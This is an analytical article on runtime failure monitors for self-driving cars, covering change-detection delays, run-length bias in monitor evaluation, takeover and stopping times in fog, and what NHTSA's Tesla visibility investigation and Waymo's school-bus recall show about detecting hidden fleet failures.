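The offset $\zeta$ is the distance allowed in each block before it adds to the running total $W_k$, and the alarm goes off when $W_k$ exceeds a threshold $b$. Suppose $\zeta=0.05$ and normal blocks have a distance of about 0.03, so $W_k$ stays near zero. If the distance rises to 0.15 after a change, $W_k$ grows by 0.10 per block, and the alarm goes off after three blocks with $b=0.25$ or six with $b=0.5$.

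Guo and Su adapt earlier theory to show how much this extra delay reduces false alarms. The limit on the average delay grows in proportion to the threshold $b$, while the average time between false alarms grows at least as fast as $50\,e^{qb}$ steps, where $q$ is a positive constant. If $e^{qb}$ is 1,000, doubling the threshold roughly doubles the limit on the delay but raises $e^{qb}$ to a million.

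This favourable trade-off requires the total to fall on average during normal driving. Guo and Su set the offset $\zeta$ to the average distance of normal blocks and write that this makes the total drift downward. But an offset equal to the average produces no drift, so false alarms could be much more frequent than the formula implies. A slightly larger offset would fix this but slow detection.

They tested the method on three public datasets:

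| Dataset | Traffic | AUROC | AUROC of best earlier method | False-alarm rate when catching 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM | Motorway | 0.93 | 0.88 | 24% |
| nuScenes | Mixed urban | 0.89 | 0.82 | 31% |
| ApolloScape | Dense urban | 0.84 | 0.77 | 39% |

At similar false-alarm settings, the method detected changes 15–35% sooner than the best earlier method. In one comparison, the delay was 17.5 steps instead of 26.9. When Guo and Su replaced the normally distributed errors with distributions that produce more extreme values, the delay rose by only 17–18%. A simpler method was just as fast when it assumed the correct size of change (16.4 steps compared with 16.7).

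These delays are hard to convert into warning times. Guo and Su give no unit for the average time to a false alarm, which was about 2 where the delay was 17.5 steps and about 1 where it was 16.7. A monitor that waits for complete blocks of 50 steps should have a worst-case delay of about 50 steps, so the 17.5 presumably comes from overlapping blocks. At 10 steps a second, 17.5 steps take 1.75 seconds, in which a car moving at 20 metres a second travels 35 metres. At 2 steps a second, they take nearly 9 seconds. The error of a three-second prediction also can't be fully measured until three seconds later, which can add to the delay.

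Guo and Su made the changes artificially, moving recorded vehicle positions by up to a metre and by half a metre on average. This raised the average prediction error from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. They say the changes model the effects of snow, sensor faults and sudden cut-ins, but they did not test the method in real snow.

The method also monitors a traffic predictor, but a driving policy can fail even when those predictions are correct. For example, a car approaching Fail2Drive's wall with a road printed on it may have no other vehicles around it, so no prediction errors would accumulate. An end-to-end policy that doesn't output predictions would need a separate predictor.

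### How run length can make a monitor look perfect

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, October 2026) warns of an error that can make a useless monitor look excellent. In its data, which come from simulated robot arms rather than cars, a successful run ends as soon as the robot finishes the task, while a failed run continues until time runs out. Successes took a median of 13 planning steps and failures took 28, and the number of steps alone separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 1.000.

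Many evaluations score each run by the monitor's highest output and check whether failed runs score higher than successful ones. But a longer run has more chances to produce a high score. If failed runs last 28 steps, successful runs last 13, and the monitor outputs pure noise, the highest of the 41 values in a pair of runs is equally likely to be any of them. The failed run therefore scores higher with probability $28/41$, which gives the monitor an AUROC of 0.68.

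The effect can be larger with real scores. The four monitors that Li and colleagues compared had AUROCs between 0.836 and 1.000 over whole runs. On only the first five planning steps, which every run reached, the AUROCs fell to between 0.444 and 0.629, and none was distinguishable from guessing. This test had only 14 failures in 500 runs, so it couldn't rule out a modest early signal.

A second test, with an extra object in the scene, had 51 failures. At each step, Li and colleagues compared only runs that were still going, so that all had lasted equally long. One monitor, which checks whether the robot's action changes when someone rewords its instruction, had a weak signal from the start (about 0.6). The others were at chance until about the eighth step, and two reached 0.70–0.79 only by about the twelfth. The later comparisons include only the slower successes, which may not be typical.

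*What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) found the same error in a method for sorting good robot demonstrations from bad ones. A measure based on path length had an AUROC of 1.000, which fell to 0.500 when the researchers cut all recordings to the same length.

The robot results of Bhardwaj and colleagues may also be affected, because their run-level figures use the highest score from each run. Their progress monitor had an AUROC of 0.909 by that measure and 0.788 when they scored each moment separately. Its score compares estimated progress with elapsed time, so it rises if a run goes on too long without progress. This is a reasonable but late sign of failure. At a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the five monitors in their timing test caught between 0% and 11% of failures in the first quarter of a run. On average, the alarms came 53–75% of the way through the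 run.

In driving tests, drive length can bias a monitor's score in either direction. A simulated drive that ends in a crash is shorter than a successful one, which makes the monitor look worse than it is. A car that gets stuck runs until the time limit, which makes the monitor look better than it is. An evaluator should therefore ask for the AUROC of drive length alone and for results on stretches of equal length. An alarm should count as a success only if it leaves the car enough time to respond.

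### How much clear road the response needs

Suppose fog limits the clear view to 60 metres and the car can brake at 7 m/s². During the reaction time $t_r$ it continues at speed $v$, and then it brakes. It can stop within the distance $d$ if

$$v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2a}\le d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v_{\max}=-a\,t_r+\sqrt{a^2t_r^2+2ad}.$$

An automatic system with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds can stop from about 92 km/h, while a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react can stop from only about 59 km/h. At 92 km/h, that driver would travel 64 metres before braking and hit a stationary obstacle at full speed.

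| Total reaction time | Highest safe speed, dry road (7 m/s²) | Highest safe speed, wet road (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| System, 0.5 s | 92 km/h | 72 km/h |
| System plus a detection delay of 1.75 s | 62 km/h | 53 km/h |
| Driver, 2.5 s | 59 km/h | 51 km/h |
| Slow driver, 5 s | 38 km/h | 35 km/h |

A monitor that takes 1.75 seconds to gather evidence therefore removes nearly all of the system's advantage over the driver.

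If the car is already travelling too fast when an obstacle appears at the edge of the fog, no alarm about that obstacle can come early enough, so some alarms must come before the view is lost. If a car approaches a fog bank at 110 km/h and brakes gently, at 2 m/s², the system must start reacting about 84 metres before the fog to enter it at 92 km/h. If a driver has to do the braking and needs to enter at 59 km/h, the warning must come about 243 metres before the fog. A system can slow the car in time by measuring how far it can see and reducing speed as that distance shrinks, without having to recognise anything as out of distribution. This doesn't help with the printed wall, where the camera appears to have a long clear view.

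### How long a driver needs to take over

The driver's 2.5 seconds are close to one published average. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers from automated driving. In one large analysis it covers, drivers first steered or braked deliberately an average of 2.72 seconds after the request, though the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Another analysis, of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, found an average of only 1.14 seconds, perhaps because those drivers were already watching the road.

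The average takeover time is a poor basis for a deadline, because a minority of drivers take much longer and a driver's first deliberate input is only the start of control. Liang and colleagues list studies that recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds before the car reaches its limit. Across the studies where they could calculate it, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended time left another 6 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car travels 264 metres in those 8.65 seconds. In fog with a 60-metre view, even a common allowance of 7 seconds would be enough only below 31 km/h. However, drivers given far more time than necessary may see no problem and dismiss the request as a false alarm.

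On real roads, danger often continues after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using openpilot or factory driver-assistance systems. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch to manual control.

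These figures don't measure responses to an alarm. In 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act while the system was still on, so many drivers had already noticed a reason to intervene. A driver who first learns of the problem from an alarm will probably need longer. The braking example also assumes 7 m/s², which is harder than most drivers braked. In the 323 cases of rapid closing that Wang and Zhou reviewed, drivers braked harder than 5 m/s² after takeover in only 17%. Some of the others may not have needed to brake harder. Braking at 5 m/s² instead of 7 m/s² lowers the driver's limit in fog from 59 to 54 km/h.

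### Choosing between handover, slowing and stopping

Let $p$ be the probability that an alarm is real, $B$ the harm that a response prevents when it is real, and $C$ the cost of responding for no reason. The response is worthwhile if

$$pB>(1-p)\,C .$$

If one alarm in 3,800 is real, a response is justified only if the harm it prevents in a real case is at least about 3,800 times the harm it does in a false alarm. Only some responses meet this condition, so a car can use a low threshold for slowing and higher ones for handing over control and stopping.

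Slowing down is the least disruptive response. If the car drops from 100 to 80 km/h for ten seconds, the passengers lose about two seconds. At 3.6 false alarms an hour, they lose about seven seconds an hour. On a dry road, the lower speed shortens the stopping distance from 69 to 46 metres. Slowing also helps when nobody knows what is wrong, but it doesn't correct a bad plan. Sudden braking can cause a collision with a car close behind, so the car should slow gently at first.

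Handover relies on a person to understand a strange scene, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. It works poorly for an obstacle that has just appeared, because the driver may not be able to take over in time. Several false requests an hour would also teach drivers to ignore them. A driverless taxi has nobody to take over, so it has to slow or stop by itself, perhaps with advice from remote staff.

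The car can stop without a driver's help, but if it stops in a motorway lane because of a false alarm, it creates a hazard for the traffic behind it. Pulling onto the hard shoulder is safer, but the car has to find the shoulder and check that it is clear. It can't rely on its cameras to do this if the alarm went off because fog blocked their view. A fallback therefore needs sensors or software that the original fault doesn't affect.

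A car with a driver can combine these responses by slowing as soon as it asks for help. Liang and colleagues include deceleration during the request in their description of a takeover. Braking gently, at 2 m/s², slows the car from 110 km/h to 48 km/h by the end of the 8.65 seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car can stop in another 44 metres. The whole stop takes about 233 metres, less than the 264 metres a car would cover at constant speed while waiting for its driver.

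## Looking for hidden failures in a deployed fleet

When a car drives badly and gives no alarm, the failure may still appear in the fleet's records of crashes, near misses and traffic violations. Companies often publish these records as one average for all their driving. That average may hardly change even if the cars are dangerous in one particular condition.

### How an average hides a dangerous condition

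Tesla updates its safety report for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) every quarter. According to Tesla Mag, a French-language site about the company that consulted the report on 27 October 2026, cars with the system engaged drove 9.48 billion miles in North America over twelve months. They had 1,579 major collisions, or about one per 6 million miles. A collision counts as major if an airbag or another restraint deployed.

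Suppose a share $w$ of those miles is in some condition, such as dense fog, where the collision rate is $k$ times the rate $R_0$ everywhere else. The average rate $R$ is then

$$\frac{R}{R_0}=1+w(k-1).$$

If $w$ is 0.1% and $k$ is 20, the average rises by 1.9%, or about 29 collisions. But a count of 1,579 varies by chance alone with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{1579}\approx 40$, or 2.5%, so nobody could find the fog problem in the total.

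Comparing two years doesn't help much, because both totals vary by chance. With counts this large, the rate has to change by about 7% before the difference is statistically significant. A condition that accounts for 0.1% of the miles would have to be about 70 times as dangerous as the rest to change the rate that much.

A general improvement can also hide a new problem. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives an earlier edition's figures of 830 major collisions in roughly 4.4 billion miles. The rate in the October edition is about 12% lower. If a software update had made fog 20 times as dangerous in the meantime, the overall rate would still have fallen by about 10%.

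The 2.5% figure for chance variation assumes that collisions happen independently. Tesla's European dashboard includes a check of this assumption for January to October 2025. If collisions are independent and their rate is steady, the variance of the daily counts should be about equal to their mean. With the system engaged, the variance was within 5% of the mean on every class of road. For manually driven Teslas on highways, the variance was 3.7 times the mean, so those collisions were concentrated on certain days, perhaps because of weather. Cars using the system had less than one major collision a day on any class of road, which is too few to rule out similar clustering, so the true chance variation could be larger than 2.5%.

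Most criticism of Tesla's report concerns its comparison with human drivers. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* examines the November 2025 edition and concludes that none of its headline claims stands up to scrutiny. But even a fair comparison of averages would not reveal the problem with driving in fog.

### Counting collisions and miles by condition

A rate for one condition needs both the number of collisions $n_c$ and the number of miles $m_c$ in that condition:

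$$r_c=\frac{n_c}{m_c}.$$

In the fog example, the cars drive 9.48 million miles in fog and have 31 collisions, compared with the 1.5 expected at the rate for the rest of their driving. Chance is not a plausible explanation for that difference. Even a tenth of the data, with three collisions where 0.15 were expected, would justify an investigation. The excess is hidden in the total but obvious once somebody has recorded the miles driven in fog.

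Tesla's European dashboard shows how much a breakdown can change. It gives major collisions by class of road for North America in the first ten months of 2025, for cars with the company's newer computer:

| Road | Collisions, system engaged | Miles, system engaged | Rate per million miles | Rate, manual driving with active safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 1,206 million | 0.118 | 0.213 |
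| Arterial | 29 | 201 million | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 162 | 423 million | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access | 49 | 82 million | 0.597 | 0.999 |
| All roads | 382 | 1,912 million | 0.200 | 0.507 |

The bottom row suggests that the system reduces major collisions by 61%. However, drivers used it mostly on highways, which account for 63% of its miles and only 46% of manual miles, and highways have the fewest collisions per mile. To remove this difference, one can calculate how many collisions manual driving would have had on the same mix of roads:

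$$1206\times0.213+201\times0.459+423\times0.760+82\times0.999\approx 752.$$

The 382 actual collisions are 49% fewer than that. Road class therefore explains part of the apparent advantage, and weather could explain more of it or hide a larger advantage. For example, if drivers switch the system off in heavy snow, the most dangerous miles are driven manually. Tesla acknowledges this kind of selection effect, but its fleet-wide data have no breakdown by weather.

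Smaller groups also make each rate less certain. The highway rate with the system engaged rose by 17% from 2024 to 2025. Even with more than a billion highway miles, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 21% to a rise of 75%, so the data don't establish whether highway driving became safer or more dangerous.

Breaking the data down further produces false alarms too. On local roads, the rate was 0.53 per million miles in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.16 in October, the only month of the fourth quarter in the data. If the true rate didn't change, the probability of a rise at least this large is about 2%. But the dashboard allows 28 such comparisons between successive quarters, so one false alarm of this size is unsurprising. The sensible response is to check whether the rate stays high in the following months.

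If a car labels its miles as foggy only when its monitor detects fog, the labels will be wrong wherever the monitor fails. Suppose the monitor detects fog on 5.5 million miles, where drivers get a warning and have 3 collisions, but misses it on another 4 million miles, where they have 28. The labels give a fog collision rate of 0.55 per million miles, while the true rate is 3.3. The 28 collisions in undetected fog count as clear-weather collisions, among more than 1,500 others.

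The labels should therefore come from a source that doesn't depend on the monitor. A company could match the time and place of each trip with weather station records, and estimate glare from the sun's position and the direction of travel.

### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

Investigators can find a failure by examining individual crashes, even without knowing how often it occurs. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into how Tesla's system performs in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with the system engaged. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

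By March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed this stage of the investigation, focuses on Tesla's *degradation detection system*, a runtime monitor meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. Tesla introduced it in 2021, when it began to remove radar from its driver-assistance system and rely on cameras alone.

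According to NHTSA, the system in the reviewed crashes did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These findings fit the definition of silent degradation.

But nine crashes don't establish how often this happens. NHTSA's summary doesn't give the number of miles driven in glare, fog or dust, and human drivers crash in these conditions too. A low overall crash count would not contradict the finding, since nine crashes are 0.6% of the 1,579 in Tesla's latest annual figure.

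The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted the required report seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. The filing doesn't include the date when Tesla first learned of the crash. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. Tesla doesn't claim that the update would have prevented those three, or that it would have made a difference in the other six.

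Tesla also said on an April 2025 earnings call that a method called direct photon counting had eliminated the degradation from glare. Nearly a year later, NHTSA still had no information on when this update had reached cars or which cars had it.

NHTSA then moved the investigation to a more detailed stage, engineering analysis EA26002. It covers 3,203,754 cars, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. This stage often comes before a recall, but it is not a finding that the cars are defective.

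### Crashes missing from the count

The reported number of crashes may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that happened with the system engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. Jalopnik mentions a separate investigation into late crash reports from Tesla.

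Under-reporting does the most damage to a comparison when it differs between conditions. If a company identifies a share $q_c$ of the crashes in fog and a share $q_0$ of those elsewhere, the danger in fog appears to be

$$k_{\text{observed}}=k\,\frac{q_c}{q_0}$$

times as great. With a true ratio of 20, and with 30% of crashes identified in fog and 90% elsewhere, fog appears only 6.7 times as dangerous. If the company misses the same share everywhere, the ratio is correct, although both rates are too low.

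According to Tesla Mag, the safety report counts a collision only if an airbag deploys or the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A two-tonne car that hits a 70-kilogram pedestrian at 100 km/h slows by only about 3 km/h from the impact alone. The statistics might also, then, leave out a death like the one in November 2023 unless an airbag deployed.

Tesla counts a collision against the system if it was active at any point in the five seconds before impact, even if the driver had taken over. NHTSA uses 15 seconds in its request for crash data. If a driver takes over in fog and crashes eight seconds later, NHTSA would count the crash and Tesla wouldn't. A longer window includes more crashes that the system helped to cause, but also more that the driver caused alone.

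An independent source, such as police reports or insurance claims, can reveal crashes that a company's own search missed. If investigators can match the two lists, they can also estimate how many crashes are missing from both, using the same capture–recapture method used for dangerous events in a fleet.

### Measuring the delay before a warning

In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for data that would show where delays occur in warning the driver. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency requested the intervals between the obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it, the driver getting an alert, and the system disengaging. For each crash, it also requested the time between the last visibility alert and the impact.

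Let $t_v$ be the moment when the obstruction comes into view, $t_r$ the moment of recognition, $t_a$ the alert and $t_c$ the crash. The driver's warning time is

$$t_c-t_a=(t_c-t_v)-(t_r-t_v)-(t_a-t_r).$$

Suppose fog comes into view ten seconds before the car would hit a stopped vehicle. If recognition takes seven seconds and the alert follows one second later, the driver has two seconds to respond, less than the average response time of 2.72 seconds in the takeover research. A faster alert could save at most one second, so Tesla would have to speed up recognition. If recognition took one second and the alert another seven, the driver would still have two seconds, but Tesla would have to speed up the alert instead.

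Averages of these intervals can mislead because they leave out the cases that the system never recognises. If the system recognises 70 of 100 foggy stretches after one second and never recognises the other 30, the average recognition time is still one second. A better measure is the share of all 100 stretches in which the driver got an alert early enough. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system can't recognise at all.

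An alert in the car's log doesn't prove the driver noticed it. The letter asks Tesla to separate visual alerts, alerts with sound and alerts the driver never sees. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A silent yellow message might appear in time and still be easy to miss, particularly if the driver is looking at the road.

The letter also covers the monitor's thresholds. Tesla must describe every update since April 2023 that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and any effect on missed detections. It must also state how many examples of fog, dust and glare it used to train and test two versions of the monitor, with counts of correct and incorrect results. These figures would show whether Tesla had made the monitor less sensitive to avoid annoying drivers.

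Another request concerns a document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had already given to NHTSA. The regulator considers it relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone isn't evidence of what Tesla's engineers found.

Even with a complete reply to NHTSA, investigators might not be able to calculate a crash rate in fog, because the agency asks for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model but not by visibility. They would still have to estimate the miles driven in fog, for instance from weather records.

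Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026 and does not appear to be public. Much of it may stay confidential because companies can ask NHTSA to withhold business information. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents then on the investigation's page were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

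### Which software was driving

The Tesla crashes don't prove that imitation learning fails in fog, because NHTSA's summaries don't give the software version in any of the nine crashes. NHTSA requested that information from Tesla in the July letter. The fatal crash of November 2023 may well have happened before the car had an end-to-end system, because Tesla released that system widely only in 2024. Earlier versions relied more on hand-written planning code.

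Tesla and the victim's family settled on undisclosed terms in June 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), a Chinese news report. A lawsuit might have made the version and other details public. The woman had got out of her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident. According to the report, Tesla says it has updated its camera hardware and improved its software.

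Even if all nine cars used end-to-end software, that wouldn't prove imitation caused the crashes. Glare can blind a camera whatever software processes the image, and a modular system with the same cameras might have missed the same vehicles. Separating the causes would require running both kinds of software on the same recorded sensor data, then testing them in closed loop.

The case is much better evidence about the monitor than about how the policy was trained. Tesla's system for recognising poor visibility gave no warning, or a very late one, in the crashes NHTSA reviewed. That weakness would make the monitor inadequate for a policy trained by any method.

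### Waymo's recall for passing school buses

Waymo's problem with school buses shows how hard it can be to tell whether a fix has worked. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past while the signals were still on.

According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software already had a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After this change, the software began to sometimes treat a car waiting for a school bus as if it were in the bus's way and should move on.

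Waymo deployed that release broadly in mid-September. The first known event came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then passed a bus. Field monitoring detected the event, but Waymo determined only later that it was the first. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Waymo decided on 30 October to send out an urgent fix, and all affected cars had it by 17 November.

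Eight weeks passed between the first known event and a complete fix. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, so the cars covered around 16 million miles in that time. When thousands of cars use the same software, many can quickly repeat the same wrong decision, though an update can also reach all of them within days.

Crash statistics could not have revealed the problem, because none of these events caused a collision. Waymo counted 12 related traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November. In December it announced a recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles according to the final report. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company's claim that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that figure is correct, it does not measure whether the cars stop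 for school buses.

Much of the evidence came from outside Waymo. Cameras on Austin's school buses record vehicles that pass illegally, and they work independently of the cars' software. The school district had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars by late November, according to NHTSA's correspondence with the company. Education Week (2026) reported 23 by late January, and the district said that violations had continued after the recall.

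### Did the fix work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, RQ26006, into whether the remedy was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the regulator's filing, reports that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The filing covers 2,895 vehicles but doesn't give the total number of incidents. Waymo answered that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

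Most incidents could come after the fix even if it worked, because the period after the fix was much longer. There were about nine weeks of school from mid-September to 17 November 2025, and roughly 35 from then until the inquiry opened. If nothing had changed, about 80% of incidents would have come after the fix. Even if the fix had cut the weekly number of incidents by 70%, there would have been 10.5 afterwards for every 9 before.

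This calculation assumes that NHTSA counted incidents evenly over the whole period. If it collected most of them in the first few weeks after the fix, a majority would be much worse for Waymo. Fleet growth also matters, since a larger fleet encounters more buses. The evidence does show that illegal passes continued, which is enough reason to look for their causes.

Waymo's statement that it received no citations could be strong evidence of a later improvement. At the autumn 2025 rate, one would expect nearly 40 citations in the roughly 23 school weeks from March to early November, so zero would be very unlikely unless something had changed. But the change might be in how violations were recorded rather than in the driving, because a citation also requires a camera or witness and an authority that decides to act. In Waymo's first event, the car passed a bus illegally without getting a citation.

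The cars' exposure to buses may have changed too. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo had declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service. If Waymo later reduced driving at school times, a drop in citations would partly reflect fewer encounters with buses.

The most useful rate is therefore the number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus, separately for each software version and each cause. The following figures are invented:

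| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with a stopped school bus | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Passes caused by the recalled fault | 18 | 2 |
| Passes with another cause | 2 | 20 |
| All illegal passes | 20 | 22 |
| Illegal passes per encounter | 1.0% | 0.22% |

In this example, the fix nearly eliminated the fault it was meant to correct, even though most illegal passes happened after it. Most of those later passes had other causes. Only two passes before the fix had other causes, which is too few to tell whether those causes became more common.

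At least one real case after the fix seems to have had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

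In this case the human fallback failed. Better detection of unfamiliar situations would not have helped, because the car had already signaled its uncertainty by stopping and asking a remote worker. Waymo would need to improve the worker's view or instructions, or have the car wait when its own evidence contradicts the worker's answer.

None of these filings shows that Waymo's training method caused the illegal passes. The recall report attributes them to an interaction between a new prediction method and an existing rule or preference about blocking other vehicles, and it doesn't specify which of these Waymo trained on human driving. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents.

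The original fault also differs from a failure on an unfamiliar input, because school buses are common in American traffic and, by Waymo's account, its older software did not show this behaviour. Replaying recorded school-bus encounters might have exposed the change before the August release, if the simulation ran long enough for the stopped car to start moving again.
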